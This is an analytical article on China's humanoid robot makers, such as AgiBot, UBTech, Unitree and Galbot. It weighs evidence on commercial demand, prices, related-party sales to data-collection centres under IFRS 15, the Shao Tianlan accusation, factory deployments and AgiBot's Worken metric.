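Repeat orders would be better evidence than any of these shares, because a customer can buy one robot out of curiosity but is unlikely to buy a hundred more unless the first was useful. Clear examples of repeat orders are rare. Lin and Wang report that most industrial tenders in the first half of 2026 were for prototype tests, showrooms and training pilots rather than routine repeat purchases for production lines.

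Galbot's business in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, shows how hard it can be to tell why a customer buys robots. The company won an order there worth about 10 million yuan in August 2025. In June 2026 it was the top-ranked bidder for another, worth 236 million yuan. Xu reports that the purchaser this time was a company founded in July 2025 and owned by a city investment firm and a subsidiary of the liquor maker Wuliangye. Local officials may have liked the first robots, or they may simply have decided to build up a robot industry.

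Parts suppliers see larger orders too. Tan Peng of the components maker Zhuoyu (卓誉科技) told Beijing News (新京报) in *机器人运动会探营* (2026) that robot makers used to build 8 to 50 machines at a time to test a design, but that between ten and twenty of his large customers now build 1,000 or more of a proven model. The larger batches are good evidence that designs have settled, but Tan's customers are robot makers, who may be building ahead of demand. He called the lack of settled uses the industry's biggest problem.

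Even a signed contract may not lead to a full order. In November a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Zhaofeng signed a 299.9 million yuan robot contract with the operator of a sports park in Jinhua. According to *签约近3亿元机器人创新服务平台项目* (Huang [黄], 2026), the operator will order in batches as it needs them and pay only for what it buys. Zhaofeng warned that the contract value might not all become revenue. Continued orders after the first batches would be more informative than the contract value.

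Yao is therefore right that commercial use is growing, but there isn't yet enough evidence that it has replaced demonstrations, research and publicly funded projects as the main source of demand.

### Prices

The prices below cover very different machines, and some include software or installation.

| Robot | Price (yuan) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Swancor Q1 | 19,999 | Starting price |
| Unitree R1 | 39,900 | List price |
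| AgiBot Lingxi X2 | 155,000 | Online price of one version |
| Human-looking guide robot | 150,000–180,000 | Seller's quote |
| Unitree humanoids, 2025 | 166,400 | Average sale |
| Galbot's bid in Yibin, June 2026 | 472,000 | Average across 500 machines |
| UBTech full-size humanoids, first half of 2026 | 641,000 | Average sale |
| Galaxea retail robot | up to 1,000,000 | Quote for a complete system |

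The Yibin average covers 380 wheeled robots, 80 heavy-load robots, 30 retail booths and 10 robot dogs, so it isn't the price of any particular model.

Prices vary partly because a full-size robot needs stronger motors and a larger battery than the small Q1. Industrial customers also pay for hands that can grip, more computing power and engineers to adapt the robot to the job. The R1 and Q1 are much cheaper than the average Unitree humanoid, but they can't replace a robot that has to lift boxes.

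Businesses judge the price against wages. One visitor to the August conference wanted a robot to sell goods on a shopping street in Shenzhen. A company quoted him 100,000 yuan, which he found too expensive because he could hire a person for 6,000 yuan a month. The robot would have had to do the person's entire job for almost 17 months to recover its price.

The average price of a humanoid may not be falling, even though the cheapest models are getting cheaper. IDC's 2025 figures, reported by CGTN, work out at about $24,400 per robot, while Counterpoint's for the same year give about $31,000. For 2026, Smart Analytics Global forecasts revenue of $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 robots, or about $26,700 each, according to TechRepublic. The firms count differently, so these figures don't prove that the average is rising.

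### How revenue can rise while prices fall

Revenue is the number of robots sold multiplied by their average price, so it rises after a price cut if the number sold grows enough to more than make up for the cut. Suppose a company starts with Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales and a gross margin of 60%, about Unitree's margin across all its products. It then cuts prices by 30% and sells twice as many robots.

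| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 5,215 | 10,430 |
| Average price | 166,400 yuan | 116,480 yuan |
| Revenue | 868 million yuan | 1,215 million yuan |
| Cost of making each robot | 66,560 yuan | 66,560 yuan |
| Gross profit per robot | 99,840 yuan | 49,920 yuan |
| Total gross profit | 521 million yuan | 521 million yuan |

The company builds and delivers twice as many robots and its revenue rises by 40%, but its gross profit stays the same. Any increase in research or advertising spending would therefore reduce its net profit. If making more robots cut the cost of each one to 56,560 yuan, for example, gross profit would rise by about 104 million yuan.

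The average price can also fall without any model's price changing. A maker that sells 100 robots at 600,000 yuan and 100 at 40,000 yuan takes in 64 million yuan, an average of 320,000 yuan each. If it sells 110 of the expensive model and 1,000 of the cheap one the next year, revenue rises to 106 million yuan while the average price drops to about 95,000 yuan.

### Sales in Europe

AgiBot formally entered the European market with a launch in Munich, where it presented its robots and industrial systems for German customers, according to Fan. A person familiar with AgiBot told ifeng that Europe was adding to the company's sales, and that Western customers had few finished robots to choose from and were relatively satisfied with AgiBot's and Unitree's.

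Other Chinese makers are selling there too. Counterpoint reports that UBTech signed a service agreement with Airbus after a trade show in January. Anyverse Dynamics (无界动力), founded in 2025, told Beijing News that it had obtained European safety certification for industrial use and begun deliveries. It also said it had won $100 million of orders worldwide in the first half of 2026, but didn't say how much came from Europe.

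AgiBot says overseas business makes up more than 30% of its total, by which it probably means revenue. If it meant robots, AgiBot would have shipped at least 2,500 abroad in the first half of 2026, based on Smart Analytics Global's count. But that firm's figures put shipments to all customers outside China at fewer than 2,900, including robots from Unitree and American makers. IDC's higher estimate of about 5,400 leaves much more room for other makers' shipments.

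### How exposed is Unitree to the United States?

The United States accounted for 13.30% of Unitree's revenue, according to its prospectus. Those sales include robot dogs as well as humanoids.

US trade policy puts them at risk. The Commerce Department opened a national-security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery in September 2025, under a law that allows the president to restrict imports or impose tariffs.

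A tariff would probably hurt Unitree's profit more than its sales if the company absorbed it. Under a hypothetical 25% tariff, Unitree would have to cut a price of 100 yuan to 80 yuan to keep the American importer's total cost the same. At its gross margin of 54% in the first nine months of 2026, its gross profit on that sale would fall 37%, from 54 yuan to 34. It could instead raise the price and accept fewer orders, which might work with universities that have no comparable robot to buy.

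An import ban would end all of these sales, but Unitree could still grow. If the United States still accounted for 13.30% of Unitree's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, sales there were about 242 million yuan. Without them, the company's revenue would have been about 1.575 billion yuan, 35% more than its total revenue a year earlier.

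## Does some of the revenue come from the makers' own partners?

Some of it does. AgiBot has won robot orders from at least two companies it owns shares in, and it later bought training data from a centre that one of them runs. The two published contracts total about 44 million yuan, or 4% of AgiBot's 2025 revenue, but its total sales to companies it partly owns may be much larger. UBTech and Leju appear to depend more on data-collection centres than AgiBot does, although there is less evidence that they buy data back from those centres.

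### How the arrangement works

In a common arrangement, a maker sells robots to a data-collection centre and buys training data back from it, and a local government supplies most of the money. Huang Siyun (黄思韵, 2026), in *数采商眼里的具身智能*, an investigation for the business magazine Caijing, describes the usual steps:

1. A local investor, often state-owned, and a robot maker set up a joint company to run a centre.
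2. The joint company buys robots from the maker, which records the price as revenue.
3. The centre's staff steer the robots through everyday tasks and record the movements.
4. The maker buys some of the recordings over the next few years, as it promised at the start.

An industry insider told Lin and Wang that makers record the data they buy as research spending rather than as a cost of the robots they sold. The makers' accounts then show fast-growing sales and heavy investment in research, both of which appeal to investors.

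The maker usually takes only a minority stake in the joint company. If it controlled the company, it would have to combine the two sets of accounts and leave out the robot sale, because a group can't earn revenue from itself. With a stake of 15% or 30%, it can still report the sale as revenue.

The local government uses the centre to attract an industry. TMTPost describes the orders as a subsidy that governments used to pay in cash. A company can record an order as sales revenue, which it can't do with a cash grant.

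### A worked example

Suppose a maker sells a centre 30 million yuan of robots that cost 15 million to build, then buys 20 million yuan of data from it in the same year. The maker's revenue depends on how much the data is worth. In the table, the maker records the data as a research expense immediately, and the figures exclude tax and other costs.

| Million yuan | Data worth 20 million | Data worth 8 million | Data impossible to value |
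|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Cost of the robots | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Gross profit | 15 | 3 | −5 |
| Research spending | −20 | −8 | 0 |
| Operating profit | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Change in cash | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Profit and cash are the same in every column, and only revenue, gross profit and research spending differ. The arrangement can therefore mislead people who judge a company by its sales, but not those who look at its cash.

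Many investors judge young robot companies by their sales, because few of these companies make a profit. Lin and Wang calculate that AgiBot is seeking a valuation in Hong Kong of 32 to 41 times its 2025 revenue. At 32 times revenue, the 20 million yuan difference between the first and last columns would add 640 million yuan to a company's value.

Timing can also inflate reported profit. If the maker sells the robots in December and buys the data the next year, it reports a profit of 15 million yuan in the first year and a loss of 20 million in the second. If it publishes the first year's accounts before it buys the data, it looks much healthier financially than it is.

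The centre has paid the maker 30 million yuan and received 20 million back, so the maker has received only 10 million in new money. The centre has to get that 10 million, plus money for wages and rent, from other data buyers or the local government.

### When must the maker reduce its revenue?

IFRS 15, the international accounting standard on revenue, requires a seller that pays its own customer to subtract the payment from revenue unless it receives a distinct good or service in return. A good or service is distinct if the seller could use it without the original sale. If the seller pays more than the good or service is worth, it subtracts the excess. If it can't reasonably estimate the value, it subtracts the whole payment. These are the three columns in the table. China's revenue standard, Accounting Standard for Business Enterprises No. 14, also requires companies to deduct payments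 to customers unless the payments are for something distinct.

Robot data probably counts as distinct, because a maker could buy similar recordings from someone else. Their value is harder to establish. Huang Siyun reports a market price of about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour for data that people record by operating real robots, which gives auditors a starting point. But a data trader told her that some centres spend that much to produce an hour of data and can't find a buyer even at a few hundred yuan. Different robots also record in different formats, so a centre's only realistic customer may be the company that sold it the robots. In that case, the price the company pays is poor evidence of the data's value.

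Splitting the deal into two contracts doesn't avoid the rule. Under IFRS 15, a company must treat contracts as one if it signs them at about the same time with the same customer, or with parties related to that customer, and negotiates them as a package. A promise to pay the customer can also reduce revenue before the company pays, even if the promise is only implied by how it usually does business.

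IFRS 15 has separate rules for repurchases, which apply when a seller takes back the goods it sold or substantially the same goods. They would cover a promise to take back the robots, but not a promise to buy data. A promise to take back the robots would also change the accounts far more. If the maker sold robots for 30 million yuan and agreed to buy them back for 12 million after three years, it would normally have to treat the deal as a rental and record about 6 million yuan of revenue a year instead of 30 million at once. If it agreed to pay 30 million or more, the deal would be a loan and the maker would record no sales revenue.

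Selling to a related party doesn't in itself reduce revenue. IAS 24, the international standard on related parties, requires a company to disclose the relationship, the amount of the transactions and what each side still owes. The company can say that the terms were the same as an outsider would get only if it can prove it.

Under IAS 28, the standard on part-owned companies, a holding of 20% or more normally means the investor has significant influence, which makes the two companies related parties. A smaller holding normally doesn't, unless there is other evidence of influence, such as a seat on the board or large transactions between the two. When an investor with significant influence sells goods to the part-owned company, it must exclude its share of the profit from its accounts for as long as that company keeps the goods.

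### AgiBot's sales in Zhuhai and Hubei

In July 2025 AgiBot won a contract worth 12.736 million yuan to supply robots for data collection and demonstrations in Zhuhai, a city in southern China. According to an earlier Caijing investigation that Lin and Wang cite, AgiBot owns 30% of the buyer, Zhuhai Zhihui Yuanqi (珠海智汇元启), and a local state-owned company that holds shares in AgiBot owns another 40%. Together they own 70% of the buyer.

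The Hubei deal is closer to the disputed arrangement because AgiBot bought data afterwards. In September 2025 AgiBot became the first-choice bidder to supply and install robots at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, with a bid of 31.016 million yuan. Bai (白, 2026) reports in *智元是时候看回启元了* that AgiBot owns 15% of Hubei Guanggu Dongzhi (湖北光谷东智), the company that invited the bids. In January 2026 the centre agreed to sell AgiBot several thousand hours of recordings of tasks such as picking up cups and folding clothes.

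Bai takes both prices from public tender announcements. The Hubei figure is less certain, because the first-choice bidder is normally named before the final award, and the eventual contract could have been for a different amount.

| | Zhuhai | Hubei |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robots | 12.736 million yuan | 31.016 million yuan |
| AgiBot's stake in the buyer | 30% | 15% |
| Share of AgiBot's 2025 revenue | 1.2% | 3.0% |
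| Data sold back to AgiBot | none reported | several thousand hours |
| Related party under IAS 28's usual 20% threshold | yes | no |

AgiBot might therefore have to disclose the Zhuhai sale as a related-party transaction but not the Hubei sale, even though it bought data only from the Hubei centre. Its auditors could still decide that it has significant influence over the Hubei centre. If they don't, a reader who checks only the related-party note in AgiBot's prospectus could miss the Hubei sale, which most closely resembles the disputed arrangement.

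AgiBot seems to have paid fairly little money back to Hubei. Bai says it paid several hundred yuan an hour for the data. At 500 yuan an hour, 3,000 hours would cost 1.5 million yuan, about 5% of the price of the robots. Even 9,000 hours at 900 yuan would cost 8.1 million, or 26%. If the data turned out to be worthless, AgiBot would still keep at least about three-quarters of the revenue, unless it has promised to buy more data later.

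Bai argues that AgiBot paid more than the industry average, which would be a reason to reduce its revenue figure. But the going rate for real-robot data is 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, according to the same article, so the several hundred yuan AgiBot paid looks normal or even low. It would be expensive only compared with recordings people make without a robot, which cost up to 200 yuan an hour.

### How much more could there be?

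The Zhuhai and Hubei contracts are small compared with AgiBot's other business. Bai lists orders from customers he considers independent, including several hundred million yuan from the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, more than 100 million from Joyson and 78 million from China Mobile. Judging by these figures alone, sales to related parties can't explain AgiBot's growth.

But 4% is better treated as a minimum. Caijing found more than ten state-linked projects that AgiBot had won directly or indirectly, several worth over 10 million yuan. The research firm Interact Analysis, which Bai cites, counted at least 30 centres that use AgiBot's humanoids, about twice as many as use Leju's. If each of the 30 had bought as much as the average of the Zhuhai and Hubei deals, AgiBot would have sold them about 656 million yuan of robots, more than a fifth of the roughly 3 billion yuan it says it took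 in between January 2025 and June 2026.

This estimate is probably too high, because the press tends to report the larger deals. AgiBot may also have no stake in most of the 30 centres and no commitment to buy their data, in which case its sales to them are ordinary. Its prospectus should narrow the range considerably.

AgiBot moved its data business into a separate company, Mifeng (觅蜂科技), in February 2026. Bai thinks the aim was to keep questions about data deals away from the company that plans to list. The move can't have helped much with the accounting, because AgiBot still controls Mifeng and must include its purchases in the group's accounts. If Mifeng pays a centre that bought AgiBot's robots, that is still a payment to AgiBot's customer.

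### UBTech and Leju

UBTech's contracts with centres are much larger. In *当机器人开始说"真话"，智元们调整叙述逻辑*, a column for the technology site DoNews, Evin (2026) lists two sets of projects that UBTech won in November 2025. The first, worth 264 million yuan, included a centre in Fangchenggang, a port near the Vietnamese border, and some other projects. The second, a centre in Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, was worth 143 million. Together they equal about a fifth of UBTech's 2025 revenue of roughly 2 billion yuan, although UBTech may have delivered many of the robots in 2026.

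Bai gives a higher total that probably includes both. UBTech signed six orders with data-collection centres between October and December 2025, for a total of 829 million yuan, about 59% of the value of all its contracts that year. Those orders were worth more than UBTech earned from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the centres may well account for much of the growth in that business.

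Bai treats these orders as part of the industry's related-party problem, but doesn't report that UBTech owns any part of the buyers or has agreed to buy their data. Without such a link, the orders are sales to publicly funded customers, and UBTech can record them in full once it delivers the robots, provided it expects to be paid. Payment is a concern because customers owed the company 2.2 billion yuan at the end of June. It would help to know how much of that the centres owe.

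The evidence on Leju is better because it comes from the company's prospectus. TMTPost reports that Beijing Shijingshan Industrial Development, a district-owned company, bought 33.4 million yuan of goods from Leju in 2025, or 12.94% of Leju's revenue. The two companies also have a contract for 82.95 million yuan of goods, which Leju hasn't finished delivering. That contract is probably the training site order that a Leju employee described to Liu and colleagues in August.

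According to trade press accounts of the prospectus, the same district authority controls both this customer and a fund that owns shares in Leju. The district is therefore both an investor in Leju and one of its largest customers. TMTPost praises Leju for disclosing this, with some reason, because investors can now decide how much weight to give the sales.

### Shao Tianlan's accusation

The arrangement was well known in the industry before Shao Tianlan publicly attacked it in September 2026. Shao founded Mech-Mind (梅卡曼德), which makes cameras and software that help industrial robots see, and listed it in Hong Kong on 1 September. About ten days later, he published two posts on the messaging app WeChat.

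Shao wrote that some embodied-AI companies used data-collection centres, rental companies and deals with local governments, investors and suppliers to create "false, unsustainable revenue" and go public within two or three years. He said these were famous, highly valued companies in Beijing and Shanghai that had appeared on the Spring Festival Gala, and he called the practice illegal, immoral and unwise. JRJ's *港股机器人CEO手撕同行* (2026) has the fullest text of what he wrote.

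In the comments under one post, Shao named Galbot, a Beijing humanoid maker, but gave no details, according to Yicai's report on the dispute, *创业公司称机器人赛道资本化* (2026). He didn't name AgiBot. AgiBot is a famous Shanghai company, but *两条朋友圈扯下具身智能遮羞布* (Gong 龚, 2026) doesn't include it among the four robot makers it lists as having appeared on the Gala.

Shao also argued that such revenue traps the companies that rely on it, since they need even more of it the next year. In the worked example, a centre that has just bought 30 million yuan of robots is unlikely to need as many again. To increase this revenue by half, the maker has to find new centres to buy 45 million yuan of robots, and at the same ratio it has to buy 30 million yuan of data. Its cash loss on the deals grows from 5 million yuan to 7.5 million.

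Shao's word "false" is much harder to support. Dongmuchu (东木褚, 2026) strongly criticizes the arrangement in *圈内人"开炮"之后，具身智能到了挤泡沫的时候* but accepts that its contracts, deliveries and payments are all real. Revenue from a real sale can be unsustainable without being false. It becomes false if the maker records more than the accounting rules allow, and Shao offered no evidence that Galbot had done so.

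### Galbot's reply

Galbot answered on 10 September with an article on its WeChat account, which Bianews (鞭牛士) summarises in *机器人行业爆发口水战* (2026). The company said it wouldn't join a pointless war of words, and that its robots had been working in industry, shops and pharmacies for two years. It gave no breakdown of its revenue and didn't address the accusation about related parties. Two days later it said that online rumours about it were untrue and that it had reported them to the police.

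Accounts differ on what Galbot reported to the police. TMTPost writes that the complaint was about Shao's remarks, while Evin writes that it was about other malicious rumours. Gong points out that Galbot's statement didn't specify. The police report therefore isn't a clear denial of what Shao said, and it isn't evidence that he was wrong. TMTPost wrote in October that no regulator or auditor had reached a finding on the matter.

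Galbot sells to state-owned buyers. The largest known example is a 236 million yuan project in Yibin, where it was the top-ranked bidder in June. But Xu doesn't list Galbot among the buyer's owners or mention any promise to buy data. The order raises questions about whether the demand will last, but public information doesn't show that it is a related-party sale.

### What each side had to gain

Shao had to explain a fall in Mech-Mind's share price. Investors had applied for 3,835 times as many shares as the public offering made available, but the price dropped below the HK$101.70 issue price on the first day and was HK$81 by 15 September. Gong suspects that Shao wanted to blame the fall on dishonest competitors. Mech-Mind, which was still losing money, would also benefit if investors began to value repeat business more highly. Existing customers provided 78% of its 2025 revenue, according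 to He An (何安, 2026) in *宇树腰斩、梅卡曼德破发*.

Galbot is a customer of Mech-Mind, so Shao risked losing business by naming it, which makes his account more credible. He may also know more about Galbot's orders than most outsiders do, though that is speculation.

Galbot had even more at stake, so it had good reason to avoid a public argument about its customers, whether or not it had done anything wrong. It had raised about 7 billion yuan at a valuation above 20 billion and was preparing to list when bankers were hearing that reviewers would look harder at revenue from centres and related parties. Gong adds that the battery maker CATL led a 1.1 billion yuan investment in Galbot and also uses its robots. An investor may become a customer simply because it likes the product, but the company then has to show that the investor would have bought the robots anyway.

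### The case for the centres

Robot makers are short of data. Bai puts the world's stock of high-quality recordings of physical tasks at about 500,000 hours in early 2026, while a general-purpose robot model may need at least 10 million. TMTPost estimates that 21,200 robots would take a full year to record 10 million hours. That is about 470 usable hours per robot, or less than two hours per working day, which is close to what centres achieve. In *估值泡沫还是真实需求？*, an investigation for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, Li, Tian and Li (李, 田 and 李, 2026) report that an operator's full day of work often yields only two or three hours of usable data.

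A start-up can hardly pay for thousands of robots and operators itself, so it makes some sense for a local government to own the equipment and sell the data. Jin Ge, co-founder of the robot maker Lingyu (灵御智能), compared this to contract farming when he spoke to Li and colleagues. The centre is the farmer, the robots are its tools, and the company agrees in advance to buy the crop at less than the market price. Jin objects only when a company tries to increase its sales by paying a high price for data it can't use. He has an interest in defending the centres, which take nearly half of Lingyu's robots.

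Jiang Zheyuan, the founder of Noetix, has a stricter standard. He considers an order real only if the customer buys robots without requiring the maker to buy data back. Noetix has had no data-collection orders this year, so this standard doesn't rule out any of its own orders.

Jin's view is closer to the accounting rules. Under IFRS 15, a maker can buy data from its customer and still record the full sale, as long as the data is useful and the price is fair. Jiang's test is easier for an outsider to apply, but it would rule out deals where both sides get something they need.

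The strongest objection to the centres is that the data companies lack doesn't have to be recorded by robots. Since the second half of 2025, companies have been turning to people who wear cameras or sensor gloves while they do ordinary work, which costs much less per hour. If those recordings are good enough, centres could stop buying robots even as demand for data keeps growing. But robot recordings capture forces and joint movements that a camera misses, so the cheaper method may not replace them completely.

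It can be hard to establish that anyone wants the data. The robot maker RealMan (睿尔曼), which ran the centre in Beijing's Shougang Park before it closed, said it had sold some of the recordings. A staff member at the organisation leading the project told Ye (叶, 2026), in *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？*, that they had no way to verify this. District officials had expected the centre, which has since reopened, to create a 5 billion yuan data market within three years.

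Tang Jincao, chairman of the investment firm Shuimu Capital, told Li and colleagues that investors have started to check for themselves how often the robots are switched on, how much electricity they use and who actually sends the payments. A large share of revenue from centres doesn't worry him if the customers are independent, the robots are running and outsiders buy the data. He becomes suspicious when sales grow very fast, the customers are close to the investors, the robots stand idle and the maker buys most of the data itself.

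### Sales in which nobody delivers anything

The data trader who spoke to Huang Siyun said he had helped a robot company with a deal worth several million yuan in which one side agreed to buy hardware and the other agreed to buy data. Both sides signed contracts and transferred money, but neither delivered anything. He said robot companies preparing to list had asked him for similar deals in recent months, and that in more complicated versions the money passed through three or four companies before returning to where it started.

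If the trader's account is true, the deal he described was a fabricated sale, because a company can't record revenue for goods it never handed over, however complete the paperwork is.

This account rests on one anonymous man's word, and Huang Siyun doesn't name any of the companies, so it isn't evidence against AgiBot, UBTech or Galbot. The man had some reason to be honest, since he was admitting his own part in the deal, but we can't tell from his story how common such deals are.

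### Did an audit halve one company's revenue?

Lin and Wang say ifeng's finance desk reported that an audit halved a leading embodied-AI company's revenue. The report remains unconfirmed, and outsiders cannot check it without a company name, auditor or amount.

The reported explanation, that nearly half the revenue came from related parties and miscellaneous sources, is also incomplete. Auditors don't remove a sale just because the customer is a related party. They would need another reason, such as undelivered robots, data the company overpaid for, or a customer the company turned out to control. They could also have moved miscellaneous income to a different line of the accounts, which would reduce revenue without suggesting that anyone had invented it.

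The cut may instead have been made in a valuation, not in the accounts. Tang said investors sometimes leave out revenue from centres when they value a company. Someone who heard that advisers were counting only half of a company's sales could easily have described it as an audit that cut revenue in half.

To have the same effect on AgiBot, auditors would have to remove about 525 million yuan from its 2025 revenue, 12 times the combined value of the Zhuhai and Hubei contracts.

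## What useful work do the robots do?

AgiBot's robots check and move tablets on a factory line in Nanchang, and several hundred of them entertain and guide visitors at a theme park in Zhuhai. These two projects have the most published figures, but nearly all the figures come from AgiBot, and none compares the robots' speed with a person's. Most other factory projects are still pilots. Unitree's founder says humanoids work more slowly than people and need training for every new task.

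### Moving, handling and working a shift

A robot that can do a backflip may not be able to pick up a screw, or may need help every ten minutes when it does. Makers teach robots to run and jump mostly in simulation, where a virtual robot tries a movement many times and the software rewards the attempts that work. Handling objects is harder to simulate because things slip, bend and stick together. To work a whole shift, a robot also needs batteries that last, motors that don't overheat and software that can recover from a mistake without human help.

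AgiBot won the most medals at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Its full-size Yuanzheng A3 also played table tennis without remote control against Olympic champion Ding Ning, according to Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *具身智能的下半场，是"卖工时"* (2026), an admiring article about the company. The small Lingxi X2 won a 100-metre obstacle race. In a library event, the wheeled Jingling G2 read labels on book spines, pulled books out and returned them to the right place.

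AgiBot used three different robots in these events, and the one that does factory work has wheels. Huxiu's comparison to one athlete winning at sprinting, weightlifting and table tennis with the same body therefore doesn't fit. The library event is the closest to a real job, but the robot only had to succeed for the length of a contest.

### How a robot model learns a task

Many makers use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually train one in four steps:

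1. They start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can recognise a tablet or a cardboard box.
2. Operators steer robots through tasks over and over. Each recording contains the camera images, the instruction and the position of every joint, many times a second.
3. The model sees the images and instruction from one moment in a recording and predicts the next short series of movements. The training software measures how far the prediction is from what the operator did, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
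4. They train the model again on recordings from one particular job, test it on a real robot and correct its mistakes.

The recordings matter because the internet has plenty of pictures of people folding shirts but almost no record of the joint movements and forces involved. Mistakes also build on each other. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the camera image may not match any recording, so the next prediction is worse. Developers therefore need recordings of operators recovering from errors as well as doing the task correctly.

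UBTech has about 11 million recordings from real robots, more than 80% of them from industrial settings, according to the China.com article, which reads like company publicity. LeiTech (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that AgiBot released one million hours of data this year and plans to release ten million next year. The million hours are about twice Bai's estimate for all the high-quality recordings in the world, so they probably include cheaper material, such as simulations or recordings of people.

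Simulation could reduce the need for recordings. AgiBot's Genie Envisioner 2.0 generates virtual environments in which robots can practise, and the company says this makes training much cheaper. Tests on real robots are still needed to show whether robots trained this way can handle real friction and soft materials.

### Which projects are past the pilot stage?

| Project | Task | Robots | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Stage |
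|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot at Longcheer, Nanchang | Loading, unloading and sorting tablets | 8 in a June test | 310 an hour | 99.99% | Factory does the upkeep | Apparently regular |
| AgiBot at Chimelong, Zhuhai | Shows, guiding, selling | 300 to nearly 500 | not given | not given | About one worker per three robots | Regular |
| AgiBot at Shangri-La hotels | Hotel services | not given | not given | not given | not given | Unclear |
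| UBTech's industrial customers | Carrying, loading, sorting, stacking | not given | not given | not given | not given | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind at Mercedes-Benz | Picking and packing car parts | not given | not given | 96% | not given | Proof of concept |

Huxiu reports that the G2 keeps up with a production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, handling 310 tablets an hour, or one every 11.6 seconds. This figure doesn't show how many people the robots replaced or how fast those people worked.

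The commentary *从Token到Worken，智元要给"物理AI"立规矩？* on DoNews gives totals of more than 64 hours, 60,000 operations and 17,000 tablets, with a success rate of 99.99%. That is about 266 tablets an hour, or 86% of the line's full pace. At that success rate, the robots would have failed about six times, or once every ten or eleven hours. This is very good if AgiBot counts every human intervention as a failure, but DoNews doesn't say whether it does.

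These totals are hard to reconcile with other reports. In an April press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, AgiBot already described the G2 as part of Longcheer's mass production line. In July, China Daily reported that eight robots had gone through round-the-clock "prototype validation" there from 23 to 28 June. LeiTech wrote the same month that AgiBot's robots had worked 105 consecutive days in leading factories, which would be 2,520 hours if they never stopped. The 64 hours probably come from one measured run, so the 99.99% figure may cover less than three days of work.

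The better evidence of regular use is that AgiBot's developers have left the site and the factory now maintains the robots itself, according to DoNews. That means the factory is treating them like any other equipment. Peng also told Gao (高, 2026), in *AI·具身会客厅｜对话智元联合创始人、总裁兼CTO彭志辉*, that the robots inspect tablets there without a break. But Longcheer hasn't published its own figures, which would be stronger evidence than AgiBot's statements.

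AgiBot's senior vice-president Yao told China Daily that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks. The faster setup saves time for a factory that wants many identical stations, but it is little guide to how long a different job would take.

At Chimelong, a theme park operator, more than 300 humanoids and robot dogs started work at over 100 spots in late September, Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *给机器人算"绩效"*. They perform, guide visitors, sell things and keep people company. Wang Chuang, an AgiBot partner and senior vice-president, said the robots had brought in more visitors, but that the staff ran into problems they hadn't planned for, such as children hugging the robots.

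In its large deployments, AgiBot began with one worker looking after each robot. One worker now looks after three, and the company wants to raise that to ten by the end of the year. At the current ratio, 300 robots need about 100 attendants. The park may still make a profit if visitors pay to see robots, but a factory couldn't justify that many attendants.

Gasgoo lists Shangri-La hotels among the places where AgiBot is testing its new measure of robot work. Without a robot count or performance data, readers can't tell whether the hotel robots are useful or just interesting to guests.

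UBTech's customer list is longer than AgiBot's but less informative. It names 13 companies, including Airbus, BYD, Geely and Foxconn, but each could have anything from one trial robot to a whole production line. According to Xinhua's *从两场世界级大会看中国机器人产业新气象* (2026), nearly ten large carmakers, including BYD, were still testing such robots on real production lines in August, mainly for carrying parts and loading machines.

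The Mercedes-Benz project is openly a trial. Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on the carmaker's production lines with 96% success. At 310 attempts an hour, that rate means about 12 failures an hour, compared with one every 32 hours at Longcheer's 99.99%. If each failure took a person two minutes to fix, the 96% robot would take up 25 minutes of that person's time every hour.

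The comparison isn't entirely fair to Google DeepMind, because car parts may vary far more than tablets on a tray. A robot that gets 96% right on a varied task could be more capable than one that gets 99.99% right on a fixed task, but it would be less useful to a factory that wanted to run it unsupervised.

### What does Worken measure?

On 29 October 2026 AgiBot launched Worken, a measure of useful robot work whose name combines "work" and "token", the unit of text that AI models process. AGIBOT (2026) calls it "a proposed framework". The formula is:

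Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output ratio

Active robots are those on the job, which excludes any stored in a warehouse. Autonomous hours are the hours they work without relying on people. The output ratio compares a robot's output with a benchmark. Koetsier (2026), in *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure*, suggests thinking of this benchmark as the work of an average human, so one Worken would be about the same as one hour of a person's work.

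Suppose a maker has shipped 100 robots. Twenty are in storage, and people control another 20 at a data-collection centre. The other 60 pack boxes in factories. They are switched on for 20 hours a day and work autonomously for 16 of those. Each packs 42 boxes an hour against a human benchmark of 60, an output ratio of 0.7.

60 × 16 × 0.7 = 672 Worken a day

That equals 84 eight-hour shifts. The shipment figure would have been 100 robots, whatever they were doing.

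Worken is a clear improvement in this respect. Robots that a maker's partners bought and left idle would count for almost nothing, as would the remote-controlled robots in data-collection centres, however much revenue they brought in. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, also favours focusing on autonomous hours, because the time a robot is switched on can hide resets, overheating and frequent help from operators.

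But AgiBot hasn't said enough about how to measure each part. The next table keeps the same 60 robots and changes only the definitions.

| Definition | Calculation | Worken a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 × 16 × 0.70 | 672 |
| Benchmark of 50 boxes an hour instead of 60 | 60 × 16 × 0.84 | 806 |
| Every switched-on hour counts as autonomous | 60 × 20 × 0.70 | 840 |
| Both changes | 60 × 20 × 0.84 | 1,008 |

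A maker could raise its score by 50% without improving its robots. O'Shei expects the benchmark to cause the most argument, because people adapt to awkward packages and a robot's ratio depends on how narrowly someone defines the task. The benchmark for a dancing robot is also unclear, because a human may dance much better but visitors may have come to see the robot.

Worken also doesn't count the work of the people who look after the robots. With one attendant for every three robots, the 60 robots in the example need 20 attendants at a time, or 400 hours of human work a day. Subtracting those hours leaves the customer a net gain of 272 hours. If AgiBot's robots needed only one attendant for every ten, the net gain would roughly double to 552 hours, but the Worken score would stay the same.

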